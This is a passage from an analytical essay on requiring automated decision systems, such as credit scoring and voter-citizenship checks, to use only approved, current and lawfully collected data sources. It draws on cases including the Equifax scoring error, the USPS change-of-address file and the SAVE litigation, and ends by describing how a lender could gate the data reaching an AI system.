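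Suppose a borrower repays a loan on the 10th. The bank includes the repayment in its data as of the 16th, which it must send by the 20th and the bureau must load by the 23rd. If the bureau rejects the record because of a formatting error, the bank has until the 27th to send a corrected one. Even without errors, a repayment can take 13 days to reach the file, or 15 if the borrower makes it on the 1st. The average under these deadlines is about 11 days, including seven for sending and loading. Reporting twice as often would save only about two days.

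The monthly full file is a sensible safeguard. When a bank sends only changes, the bureau can't tell whether an account is missing because nothing changed or because the bank forgot it, but it can find the omission by comparing the next full file with its own records.

EconoTimes' *India Sets Four Monthly Credit Data Reference Dates for Lenders* points out that the schedule covers reporting but doesn't say when bureaus must recalculate scores, so a lender could receive an up-to-date file with an old score. Enforcement is also slow, since the bureaus send the central bank a list of late lenders every six months, "for information and monitoring purposes". Hindustan Times' *Your credit score just got more immediate* (2026) notes that faster reporting can hurt borrowers as well as help them, because missed payments and new loans also show up sooner.

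### The postal change-of-address file

The US Postal Service (USPS) runs a nearly complete certified-source regime for addresses. When people move, they can file a form to have their mail forwarded, and USPS collects the permanent moves in a file called NCOALink. The file contains about 160 million moves on average, according to *USPS Required Text* from Precisely, a software company that holds a licence. USPS updates the file weekly and keeps each move in it for four years.

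Only licensed firms can use NCOALink, the USPS change-of-address data. Full-service licensees get all 48 months of moves, and limited-service licensees get the latest 18. USPS's *NCOALink Limited Service Provider Licensee Performance Requirements* (2023) sets the terms for limited-service licensees. They must install each weekly file within seven business days and destroy files more than 45 days old. They must also apply a "Daily Delete" file to account for entries withdrawn between weekly updates. At least once a year, USPS sends each licensee an audit list of names and addresses whose correct results it already knows. The licensee must get at least 99 percent right and produce no unexpected matches. A licensee that fails has 30 days to fix the problem before USPS suspends it and stops sending data.

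A licensee that keeps to the schedule never works from a file much more than two weeks old. Users can still miss moves if they check too seldom. An election office that checks its roll every two years through a limited-service licensee won't see moves from the first six months. Some licensees offer an add-on that, according to USPS, shows that a person moved 19 to 48 months ago but not where they went.

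USPS also restricts what licensees may do with the data. Its *NCOALink Full Service License Agreement* (2020), since replaced by newer versions, allowed licensees to use the data only to prepare mail and barred them from compiling lists of movers to sell. Breaking that ban automatically ended the licence.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, a state can also use change-of-address data from these licensees to meet its duty to look for voters who have moved. If a voter seems to have moved within the same registrar's area, the registrar updates her address and sends her a notice. If she seems to have left the area, the state must send her a forwardable card. It can then remove her only if she confirms the move in writing, or if she doesn't return the card and doesn't vote through the second federal general election that follows.

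A card sent in July 2026 can therefore lead to removal only after the November 2028 election, and one sent in January 2027 only after the November 2030 election. By design, the law keeps some outdated entries on the roll for years, because removing someone who hasn't moved is the worse mistake. Wisconsin, whose postcards to suspected movers missed most of the errors, is one of a few states exempt from this law.

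The law also covers a voter who finds at the polls that the records wrongly show she has moved. She can vote after affirming, orally or in writing, that she still lives at the old address, which solves the problem for her faster than any scheduled refresh of the records would.

### Deleting on time

Keeping a source current also means removing facts that no longer count, even if they are true. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22.

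At the end of a personal insolvency in Germany, a court can release the debtor from the debts she couldn't pay. The public insolvency register shows this discharge for six months, but Germany's credit agencies copied it and kept it for three years under their industry's code of conduct. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that lenders still treat a discharge as a bad sign, although it is meant to let the person return to economic life. The German legislature had decided that six months was long enough. The Court held that private agencies may not keep the information longer than the register does and must delete it as soon as possible once the time is up.

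An accuracy test would not have caught this, because the discharge really happened. Lenders can reasonably argue that a discharge helps predict default. The Court didn't dispute that, but it ruled that after six months the debtor's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing about the discharge.

The natural rule for a certified-source requirement is that a copy expires no later than the original, so every copy a lender stores must carry the record's expiry date. A refresh that only adds and overwrites records never removes any, and a full reload can restore deleted entries. CFPB (2025), the US consumer-finance regulator, found in a consent order that Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, had failed to prevent such reinsertions after successful disputes. Whoever keeps the data therefore needs to check every new file against a list of deleted entries.

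The ruling relies on the period that the legislature set for a public register, but no such period exists for a missed payment that a bank reports directly to an agency. The Court also left it to the German judges to decide whether SCHUFA may hold a parallel copy even during the six months.

If a lender may not keep a copy of the register, it could query the register at the moment of decision and store nothing. That would prevent both stale copies and late deletion, but the lender couldn't decide any cases on a day when the register was down.

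### When everyone depends on one source

If ten lenders each use a different source, and each source is wrong about 2 percent of people, almost nobody gets a wrong answer from all ten, provided the errors are independent. If all ten use the same source, 2 percent of people do. The average number of wrong answers per person is 0.2 in both cases, so an accuracy test would give the same result for both markets. But someone with a wrong record can try another lender in the first market, while in the second every lender has the same wrong record.

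Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a stronger result in 2021, in a model of firms that rank job candidates. Each firm can gain by switching to the same, more accurate algorithm, but the firms' decisions can be worse overall once all have switched.

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed code on a server that calculated credit scores. According to the CFPB, the software then calculated certain facts, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax concluded that over 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the wrong scores went to JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally, among others. A letter to Equifax from U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited a report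 that one big bank had received wrong scores for 18 percent of its applicants, with an average error of 8 points.

Equifax (2022) reported that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. That is compatible with the CFPB's figure, which counts only scores that fell. Equifax also said that the credit reports themselves hadn't changed. This is worrying for an auditor because the records were right and up to date, and the error arose between the records and the lender. A daily version of the postal audit would probably have caught it. The bureau would score a few hundred artificial files every morning and compare the results with separately calculated answers.

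Equifax says it fixed the code on 6 April, while the CFPB says 8 April. Repairing the data can take much longer than fixing the code. Another coding error in the same month duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected that code on 12 April but was still removing the duplicates in November.

The Social Security Administration receives about three million death reports a year and says that less than a third of 1 percent are wrong. Even that low error rate could leave up to 10,000 living people a year listed as dead. The agency's death data reach Medicare, other agencies, banks and credit bureaus, so one wrong entry can stop a person's pension, end their health coverage and freeze their bank account within weeks. Changing banks may not help, because the new bank may check the same data. The person has to go to a Social Security office with identification. The agency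 then corrects the record and provides a letter to show to every organization that acted on the error.

**Change Healthcare**, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims, coverage checks and requests for prior approval between American insurers and healthcare providers, handling about 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February 2024 it disconnected its systems after a ransomware attack. Pharmacies couldn't confirm what patients' insurance covered, and hospitals couldn't submit claims. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94 percent reported financial harm and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care. Change Healthcare was a channel for the data rather than its source, like China's licensed bureaus when they relay platform data. Insurers still had their records, but many organizations couldn't work without the channel.

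The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't collect October's prices afterwards, so it never published a consumer price index for that month. It also published no unemployment rate for October, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948. Many benefits, rents and contracts rise with the price index. To let the Social Security Administration set the 2026 increase in pensions, the bureau called staff back during the shutdown and published September's index nine days late.

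Sources can also disappear for legal reasons, as the overhauled SAVE did for three months in 2026.

### Choosing a fallback

When an approved source is missing, stale or disputed, a deployer with no fallback must either stop making decisions or break the certified-source requirement. A fallback is an instruction, written in advance, for what to do in that situation. On the supply side, Canada's guidance similarly asks for a release schedule with contingency plans for delays.

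The simplest fallback when a source fails is to keep using the last good value. This suits facts that change slowly and outages that end soon. If 10 percent of people move each year, a two-week outage adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the share of wrong addresses, but a two-week-old bank balance is far too out of date to use.

The last value can also be improved. The US Treasury sells bonds whose value follows the price index, and its regulations already contained a formula for a missing month. The formula moves the last published index forward by one month at the average rate of the past year. September's index was 324.800 and the previous September's was 315.301, so the October figure was

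324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604.

The Treasury uses this number permanently for bond payments, and the regulations would have required that even if the real figure had become available later, so nobody had to negotiate during the shutdown. The bureau had more trouble filling the gap in its statistics. Analysts noticed that its method in effect treated October's rents as unchanged, which held down measured inflation for months. Carrying a value forward always assumes no change, which is usually false for prices.

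When a source supplies wrong data instead of going offline, the latest stored value may also be wrong. The deployer has to return to the last value stored before the error began, so it needs dated copies and needs the source to tell it when the error began. It must also remove expired entries from the old copy, or the fallback could restore an insolvency record that the law required it to delete.

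A second approved source works better for longer failures and for silent errors, since comparing the two can reveal that one is wrong. American mortgage lenders have traditionally pulled scores from all three bureaus and used the middle one. If the true scores are 700, 705 and 710 and a coding error lowers the middle one by 25 points, the lender sees 680, 700 and 710. It uses 700, so the applicant loses 5 points instead of 25.

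The second source has to be connected and tested before anyone needs it. Change Healthcare was a clearinghouse, and two-thirds of hospitals in the hospital association's survey said it was difficult to switch to another one. The second source also needs spare capacity, because the failed source's users will all switch at once. If Baihang failed, China's other two licensed bureaus would face up to 150 million extra queries a day.

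When a lender passes a case to a human, the decision is only as good as the evidence that person has. An officer who sees the same wrong score on her screen will usually reach the same wrong answer. She needs other evidence, such as Dana's receipt for the $3,000 or a phone call to the creditor. Human review also takes time. A lender that automates 10,000 decisions a day would need more than 400 officers to replace the system at 20 minutes a case. Human decisions therefore suit disputes about single records and urgent cases during an outage, but they can't cover every case.

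The last option is to decide in the person's favour. This is right when a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, especially if someone can reverse the approval later. In the hypothetical state with 200 ineligible people among a million registered voters, letting everyone vote while the citizenship check is down risks at most 200 unlawful votes, while turning everyone away blocks 999,800 lawful voters. Medicare made a similar choice during the Change Healthcare outage. It advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals, doctors and suppliers before receiving their claims, and had recovered over 96 percent of it by June. It also urged private Medicare plans to relax their prior approval requirements.

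Loans are different because a $12,000 loan that Dana can't repay harms her as well as the lender, and nobody can easily undo it once she has spent the money. If an outage guaranteed approval, some applicants would also time their applications for outages, and a few might try to cause one. It is usually better to wait a few days, use a second source or offer a smaller amount. Waiting needs a time limit, though, because an indefinite delay has the same effect as a refusal, but nobody has to explain it. The limit should depend on the need, since a few days may be tolerable for a loan but not for insulin.

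Whatever the fallback, the deployer should log the source and version it used for each decision. If a source later reports that its data were wrong for a certain period, the deployer can then find the people affected and decide their cases again. According to the CFPB, thousands of people may have received worse credit terms because of the Equifax error. A lender without such a log would struggle to identify them.

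### Hidden common origins

Defenders of certified sources reasonably reply that much of the apparent diversity in an open data market is false. The three American credit bureaus get most of their information from the same banks and card companies, and data brokers buy from one another. A lender that uses a bureau file, a broker's profile and a vendor's score may be receiving the same late-payment record three times, and nobody in the chain has to disclose this. In the Equifax error, the CFPB found that the company sold wrong underlying figures as well as wrong scores. Other firms may have used those figures in their own scores, so a lender that avoided Equifax's scores could still have received its mistake. On this view, a certified list makes an existing dependence visible so that somebody can plan for it.

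A second source can reduce errors even if it shares a supplier with the first. Suppose two sources are each wrong about 2 percent of people. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same person in 0.04 percent of cases. If half of each source's errors come from a shared supplier, both are wrong in about 1 percent of cases. That is about 25 times the rate for independent sources, but it still halves the number of people with no correct record compared with using one source.

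During the accuracy test, an approver can measure how much two sources' errors overlap by looking up in source B the people source A got wrong. If B is wrong about 2 percent of them, its usual rate, the errors look independent. If B is wrong about half of them, the two sources probably share an origin, and B is a poor fallback for A's errors, though it may still work during A's outages. She should repeat this with different kinds of errors. For example, using the middle of three credit scores protects an applicant from a coding error at one bureau, but not from a false default that her bank reports to all three.

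The rule should require at least two approved sources with separate origins wherever these exist. Some facts have only one origin. Only the government records naturalisations, for example, so a second database of naturalised citizens would be a copy. For those facts, the list should name the source, state that it is the only one, and set a more generous fallback, which in practice means accepting the person's own documents.

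## Checking that the data were lawfully collected

A source's data can be accurate, current and correctly matched even if the source has no right to hold them or pass them on. An auditor can't tell this from the record, because a lawfully collected bank statement looks the same as a stolen one, so she has to trace the record back to the person it describes.

### What the auditor traces

Whoever first collected the data needed a legal ground, usually the person's consent or a statute. For Dana's bank transactions, that ground was the consent clause in the lender's terms of service. The auditor should ask for the screen Dana saw when agreeing to those terms and check whether it mentioned the bank data and their use, and whether Dana could have refused and still applied.

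Each new use also has to fit the purpose for which the data were collected. If the clause mentioned only checking Dana's income, it covers a program that adds up her salary payments, but probably not a model that lowers her score because she paid a debt counsellor.

Every transfer needs its own authority too. Dana's transaction data go from her bank to an intermediary, then to the lender, and perhaps on to the vendor that runs the scoring model. If nothing authorised the transfer to the vendor, the vendor's copy is unlawful even though the lender's isn't.

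An approver can settle part of whether data were lawfully collected in advance by examining the law behind each transfer route. Consent is harder to check because it covers one person and particular uses, so the auditor has to sample records. If she draws 300 at random and the supplier can show a valid legal ground for every one, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the records lack one. Under China's rules she would have to check two consents per record.

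Official sources need the same check. The best-documented example is SAVE, the federal citizenship check whose wrong flags fall mostly on naturalised citizens.

### The US Privacy Act

In the 1960s, officials proposed merging federal agencies' files on individuals into one data centre, probably indexed by Social Security number. The public outcry led to the Privacy Act of 1974. In the SAVE case, *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, the trial judge, Sooknanan (2026), sets out the Act's history and main rules.

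An agency may not disclose a person's record without her consent, even to another agency, unless an exception applies. The relevant exception is "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record.

When an agency creates or revises a system of records, it must publish a notice describing, among other things, the people covered, the sources of the records and each routine use. It must announce any new use at least 30 days ahead and let the public comment.

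Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. An agency needs a written agreement before it gives records to another agency or a state for a matching program. The recipient may not copy the records or pass them on unless a law requires it or the matching depends on it. Congress also specified that the 1988 law doesn't itself authorise a national data bank, direct links between agencies' systems, or any matching that no other law allows.

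Any federal, state or local office that asks for a Social Security number must tell the person whether she has to give it, under what authority, and how the office will use it. Someone auditing an election office should therefore read its registration form as well as its agreement with DHS, which runs SAVE. If the form doesn't mention citizenship checks, the office may have broken this rule before any federal agency receives the data.

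### The judgment against the SAVE overhaul

On 15 May 2025 DHS and the Social Security Administration signed a letter agreement to match SAVE queries against Social Security records. The new system went live a week later. Neither agency had published a notice, although DHS had done so for earlier changes to SAVE. DHS's internal privacy reviews that July and September recorded the overhaul as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act.

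The voting-rights group League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. The agencies published their notices on 31 October and 12 November, after the first court hearing.

On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan set aside the overhaul and both notices. She held that the system violated a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act, as well as the Privacy Act's disclosure limits and notice requirements. She also held that DHS had no statutory authority for the change and that the agencies had acted arbitrarily, a separate ground for overturning a federal decision.

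The judge condemned SAVE's data as unreliable, but she based her judgment on how the agencies shared them. She did not rule on the claims that the data were too inaccurate to meet the Privacy Act's requirements or that the agencies had broken the computer matching law.

### Conflicting orders

Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio had sued DHS because the old SAVE couldn't answer most of their queries. In a November 2025 settlement, DHS promised to keep Social Security searches and bulk uploads. When DHS switched these off to comply with Sooknanan's order, the four states returned to the federal court in northern Florida, which ordered DHS on 7 July 2026 to restore both features. Because the Florida court was enforcing a settlement, it didn't hear the privacy claims in full, but it said it disagreed with Sooknanan's conclusions.

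| Period | Who could use the overhauled SAVE |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 to 22 June 2026 | Any agency with an agreement |
| Late June to early July 2026 | Nobody |
| July to 25 September 2026 | Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio |
| Since 25 September 2026 | Any agency with an agreement |

The government asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend the judgment. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the court refused on 4 September, by two votes to one. The majority's main reason was procedural: the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after it lost, and had then ignored the trial judge's invitation to file a motion to have them considered. Judge Gregory Katsas, dissenting, would have considered the arguments anyway. He thought that states shouldn't suffer for federal lawyers'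 mistakes and that the two conflicting orders called for a ruling on the law.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) suspended the judgment on 25 September. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026) gives the vote as 6–3. The suspension lasts until the D.C. Circuit decides the expedited appeal and the Supreme Court has dealt with any further petition. The order doesn't decide whether the overhaul was lawful, but it is a bad sign for the challengers because the government had to show that it was likely to win.

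Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, found nothing that authorised the overhaul or overrode the two privacy laws, according to Knutson's *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (2026). (Knutson writes for Democracy Docket, whose founder's law firm filed a brief for Democratic senators in the case.) Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System* (2026) reports that Jackson saw one consolation in the rule that states may not systematically purge their rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. That ban ended with the November vote, so states can again use SAVE for its main election purpose.

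The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency see Social Security data while a challenge was on appeal, and that in April 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the injunction against that access. An approver who removes a source at the first adverse ruling may have to restore it within weeks. She should decide beforehand which court's ruling triggers removal and what happens to results obtained in the meantime.

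### The arguments about the statutes

The Social Security Administration warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programs but might be out of date for others. The challengers argue that people gave it this information to work and claim benefits, not to have their votes checked. Katsas replied that a new use need only be "compatible" with the original purpose, which is a low bar. On one reading, a new use is compatible unless it conflicts with the old one. Other courts require some real overlap, and he found that too, since the agency collects the data to establish eligibility and states use SAVE for the same purpose.

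Whether data can lawfully be reused depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose they were collected for. "Establishing eligibility" would allow almost any government check, while "running the pension system" would rule out even checks that help people get other benefits. Drafters can avoid this dispute by listing the permitted further uses of each certified source.

In its *Reply to opposition to motion* (2026), the government argued that the complaint about notice was moot. Katsas agreed that a past failure couldn't justify blocking the system in future. By then the agencies had published their notices and waited 30 days, and in his view the Privacy Act requires agencies to allow comments but not to consider them. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), her July refusal to suspend the judgment, Sooknanan answered that letting agencies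 publish after the change would erase the words "prior to" from the Act.

Katsas's view is reasonable for later searches, but it doesn't justify the early ones. He accepted that the notices couldn't authorise uses before they took effect, which was 30 November 2025 at the earliest. In October, Texas had already announced the results of checking its whole voter roll. Even on the dissent's reading, an auditor would have to treat a search from October 2025 differently from one made in January 2026.

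The Social Security Act bars officials from disclosing Social Security numbers and "related records" that they hold under any law enacted since October 1990. The government says that this doesn't cover the Social Security Administration's core files, because the agency issues numbers under the 1935 Act and collects evidence of citizenship under a 1972 amendment. Katsas added that Congress passed the 1990 rule together with provisions that let other agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, start collecting the numbers. It would make sense for the rule to cover only those agencies.

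The D.C. Circuit's majority was not persuaded, noting that laws from 2002 and 2004 changed how the agency collects and verifies information and that each SAVE search creates a new record of what matched. The majority also asked what, on the government's reading, would stop the agency from publishing every number it holds. Katsas answered that other statutes might prevent that.

The government also denies that DHS discloses anything protected to the states, arguing that an election office supplies the name and Social Security number and gets back only a citizenship result. The majority replied that confirming a number is itself revealing. It also pointed to an earlier transfer, in which the Social Security Administration sends DHS all nine digits when an office enters only the last four.

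The Department of Justice relies most on a 1996 immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1373, which requires DHS to answer states' questions about anyone's citizenship. The department argues that this duty includes the power to take reasonable steps to find the answer. Two nearby clauses forbid restrictions on exchanging citizenship information "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The department reads these clauses as overriding both privacy statutes.

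The majority's reply looks stronger to me than the government's reading, at least on the duty to answer.

The same 1996 legislation expressly allowed the Social Security Administration to match names and numbers for employers checking new hires, and it limited how anyone could use the results. Section 1373 has no such provision for voters. The argument based on the "notwithstanding" clauses is harder to rebut, but those clauses protect information about citizenship, and it's unclear whether a full Social Security number counts as that.

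In its *Reply in support of emergency motion* (2026), the government also argues that the challengers lack standing to sue, because SAVE only reports whether it can confirm someone's citizenship and it is the states that cancel registrations. The D.C. Circuit's majority pointed to two League members, naturalised citizens in Louisiana and Virginia, whose Social Security records still list them as noncitizens. Their states plan to use SAVE, so both can expect to have to prove their citizenship. One had already tried to correct the record and failed.

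If the government wins on the 1990 date, the challengers can still rely on an older confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act, which no court in the case has applied yet. They also still have their accuracy and matching claims, which are undecided.

### Europe's health data permits

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, settles many of these questions before anyone receives data. Someone who wants to reuse patients' records for research, or to train an AI system for medical use, applies to a national health data access body. The body checks the purpose against a list in the regulation and issues a permit for particular data, normally within three months. The permit holder works in a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. Patients can opt out of this reuse.

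The regulation also bans some uses of data obtained this way, including decisions that harm the people concerned, such as refusing them insurance or worsening the terms of a loan. If Dana's mother lived in France, a company could get a permit to train a model that predicts recovery from a broken hip, but her insurer couldn't use the same permit to look up her records and stop paying.

A separate data quality and utility label describes how complete, accurate and timely a dataset is, which population it covers and how its keeper has altered it. Datasets produced with public funding must carry the label, and others may. An auditor needs both this label and the permit, which deals with lawful use.

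The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but the rules on reuse mostly apply from 26 March 2029, and from March 2031 for some data, including genomic and clinical trial data. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed specifications for the label. Until then, a drafter can copy the design but has no results to learn from.

### Data brokers

American credit bureaus may release a person's file only for purposes listed in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, such as reviewing a loan application. The Act covers any firm that assembles reports it expects others to use for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. Many data brokers stay outside it by forbidding customers to use their data for such decisions.

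In December 2024 the CFPB proposed to close this gap. A broker that sold someone's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would have counted as a credit reporting agency, whatever the buyer said it wanted the data for. The proposal also covered the names, addresses and Social Security numbers that bureaus sell from their files. Consent to release a report would have needed a separate, clear disclosure and would have lasted at most a year. Businesses objected that they use the identity data to detect fraud. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying new rules weren't necessary or appropriate at the time.

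The withdrawal has a limited effect on Dana's lender, because a payroll firm that knowingly sells her salary for a loan decision is already covered. It is unclear whether the same is true of data that a broker sold for marketing and that reach the lender through a vendor's score. A certified-source requirement would have to make the vendor disclose where those data came from, because federal law doesn't reliably do so.

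State law can also end a broker's right to keep data it collected lawfully. Since August 2026, California's Delete Act has required brokers to check a state list of deletion requests at least every 45 days. A consent document from 2024 therefore doesn't show that a broker may still hold the record.

### Deleting models

If a lender trains a model on data it had no right to use, deleting the data does not remove what the model learned from them. The Federal Trade Commission has therefore required companies to destroy the models too. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, imposed this requirement because the company had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 the commission settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without proper parental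 consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms built on the data.

The 2023 order against Rite Aid comes closest to involving a consequential decision. The pharmacy chain's face recognition system wrongly marked shoppers as suspected thieves, and staff followed some of them or told them to leave. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition for security for five years.

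All three companies agreed to these terms, so the cases don't show how far a court would go against a company that contested them. Destroying a whole model is also a blunt remedy if only 1 percent of its training records were collected unlawfully. For a loan score, though, the loss needn't be severe. A lender that logged the origin of each record can remove the unlawful ones and retrain, probably within a day, but a lender without such a log may have to start again with new data.

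Companies that use someone else's model also have a duty to check how its training data were handled, at least in Europe. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a company deploying such a model should assess whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed personal data.

### Barring data that are accurate

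One argument for excluding unlawfully collected data, even when they are accurate, is that fines alone may not deter lawbreaking. Suppose such data earn a lender $2 million a year, and it faces a one in five chance of a $1.5 million fine. The expected fine is $300,000, so breaking the law is profitable. If the lender must show that the data were lawfully collected before using them, it never earns the $2 million. This requirement works less well when someone else broke the law, such as a broker that lied about consent, although lenders who lose data that way will start demanding proof.

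Accuracy also does nothing to cure an invasion of privacy. A stolen medical chart does more damage if it is correct.

Unlawful reuse can also make the source less accurate. Social Security's citizenship records depend partly on new citizens volunteering updates. If they expect the agency to pass everything on to immigration officials, some will not report their new status, though it is hard to guess how many.

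The main objection is that exclusion can hurt the person whose rights the rule protects. Dana's bank transactions may be the only evidence that she has enough money left each month to repay the loan. Utah used SAVE to clear most of the voters whose status was uncertain. If the state had to discard those results, it would need to find other evidence for each voter or ask the voter for documents.

A one-sided rule handles most of this. The deployer may not use unlawfully obtained data against a person, but the person may choose to have the data used in her favor. Under this rule, the lender would run the model without Dana's transactions. If that led to a refusal, the lender would tell her why it excluded the data and offer to run the model again with them. The collector would still pay any penalty, since otherwise the lender could gather data illegally and ask permission later.

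If most people with healthy accounts consent, a lender may start to treat refusal as a bad sign, so the rule has to forbid that inference. The rule also bars only the record, and the fact it contains can still be established by other lawful means. A state that couldn't use SAVE's flags could still ask voters to prove their citizenship under its own lawful procedures, but it couldn't write only to the people SAVE had flagged, because choosing whom to ask would itself be a use of the barred data.

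## Applying the rule inside an AI system

Dana's lender could write "use only approved sources" into its system's instructions, but the system might not follow them. It is safer for the lender's own software to keep unapproved data from reaching the system. Ordinary code can do this for the records about Dana, but not for what a language model learned in training.

### The gate

A source gate is a program between the decision system and all its data. The system has no other connection to the outside world, so it can read only what the gate lets through. For each item, the gate looks up the source on the approver's list, checks that the approval covers this kind of decision, compares the item's age with the limit and looks for a valid legal ground. It blocks any item it can't check.

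The table shows how a gate might treat Dana's application if the rule allows applicants' own statements and requires the lender to reconfirm any debt older than 30 days before counting it against her.

| Item | What the gate finds | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Dana's own statement | Admits it, marked as unverified |
| Bureau file | Approved source, lawful, right person | Admits it, apart from the $3,000 debt |
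| The $3,000 debt | Nobody has confirmed it since March | Holds it and queries the creditor |
| Salary from the payroll firm | Source not on the list | Blocks it and asks Dana for a payslip |
| Bank transactions | Doubtful consent | Blocks them unless Dana asks the lender to use them |
| News story about layoffs | Open web page | Blocks it |
| Lender's credit policy | Internal document, current version | Admits it and notes the version |

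Each admitted item should carry an origin record that names the source and its version, the legal ground, and the identifiers that linked the item to Dana. The record should also give the date somebody last confirmed the fact and the date the lender downloaded it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, adds the people and systems that handled the data at each stage. According to the paper, the industry hasn't finished a standard format for such records. A lender with three suppliers may therefore get three formats, or no records at all, unless its contracts require the details.

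When a required item is missing or stale, the code should stop the case before the model runs and go to the fallback. Leaving this check to a language model is risky because models are worst at noticing partial gaps. *CLADE* (2026) tested small models on pages that either omitted the answer or gave only the broader category it belonged to. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, declined to answer 83.8 percent of the time on the first kind of page but only 55.3 percent on the second. The equivalent in a loan file would be an entry that shows a debt without its balance.

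### The log

If the lender refuses Dana because her debts are too high for her income, the log should point to each debt and to the salary figure, with their values and dates, and to the clause of the credit policy that sets the limit. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for such a chain, which runs from the source data through the system's inferences to the action and its effects. If the system gives a reason that no record supports, the code should reject the reason and send the case to an officer.

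A citation alone doesn't prove that a record supports a reason. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on checking scientific claims, using search scores that were either correct or corrupted by a faulty chip. In several cases a model gave the same verdict with both sets of scores but cited different evidence. For one claim, about a mechanism of nerve-cell death, the verdict was right both times, but neither cited sentence supported it. An auditor who reads only the verdicts would see nothing wrong, so the log has to include what the system read and cited, and someone has to check a sample of the citations.

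The same study shows what to do when a source corrects a record halfway through a case. An agent was choosing which drug compounds to test for heart risks, and faulty scores had changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the faulty file after the agent had read it fixed none of them, because the old values were still in the agent's working history. Restoring a saved state from before the agent read the file and supplying verified scores fixed all 39. If the creditor confirms Dana's repayment after the model has started, the lender should therefore restart her case.

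### Signed records and authentic sources

A lender that receives a payslip as an ordinary file can't easily tell whether somebody has edited it. A digital signature makes this possible to check. The issuer's software computes a short code, called a hash, from the record and signs it with a secret key. The hash changes if even one character of the record does, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this issuer signed exactly this record. A gate can run this check automatically on every item.

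The signature shows where a record came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true. If the Social Security Administration signed its outdated entry for a naturalised citizen, her record would be authentic but would wrongly list her as a noncitizen. A record that was correct when signed can also go out of date, so the issuer needs to give it an expiry date or publish a list of withdrawn records for the gate to check.

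The European Union has written this technique into law. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, which revised its digital identity rules, requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds a person's official identity data and signed statements about her. The regulation calls each fact in such a statement an attribute. An "authentic source" is a public or private repository that counts as the primary source of an attribute, or that the law recognises as authentic. A typical check would run as follows:

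1. The person asks a qualified trust service provider, a firm under official supervision, to certify an attribute such as her address.
2. The provider checks the attribute electronically against the authentic source.
3. The provider puts a signed statement in her wallet.
4. She shows it to a lender or public office, whose software verifies the signature and checks that the provider hasn't revoked the statement.

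Article 45e requires member states to make the second step possible for a minimum list of attributes where these rely on public-sector sources. The list includes address, age, civil status, nationality, qualifications and licences. States have until late December 2026, two years from the first implementing rules.

This covers more of the data needed for a voter check than for a loan decision. The list includes nationality, but financial data only for companies. If Dana lived in Vienna, she could prove her age and address this way, but not her salary or the repaid debt.

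A wallet user also starts the process herself, whereas SAVE searches federal records about voters who may not know that anyone is checking them. Her involvement makes it easier to show that the data were lawfully obtained, and she may notice an outdated entry before it harms her. But wallets are voluntary, and the regulation forbids disadvantaging people who don't use one, so the gate still needs a way to accept other documents. "Authentic" is a legal status that doesn't guarantee accuracy, so an approver still has to confirm that the register passes the accuracy tests.

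### The model's training as an uncertified source

A language model adds facts and associations from its training text to the data the gate admits. Under a certified-source requirement, that text is another source, and it fails all three conditions because no authority has approved it, nobody can show that all of it was lawfully collected, and its date is uncertain. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it.

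What a model learned in training can be a very good source. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that models with more than 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, did very well on English medical questions without any documents. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model used the guideline it was given.

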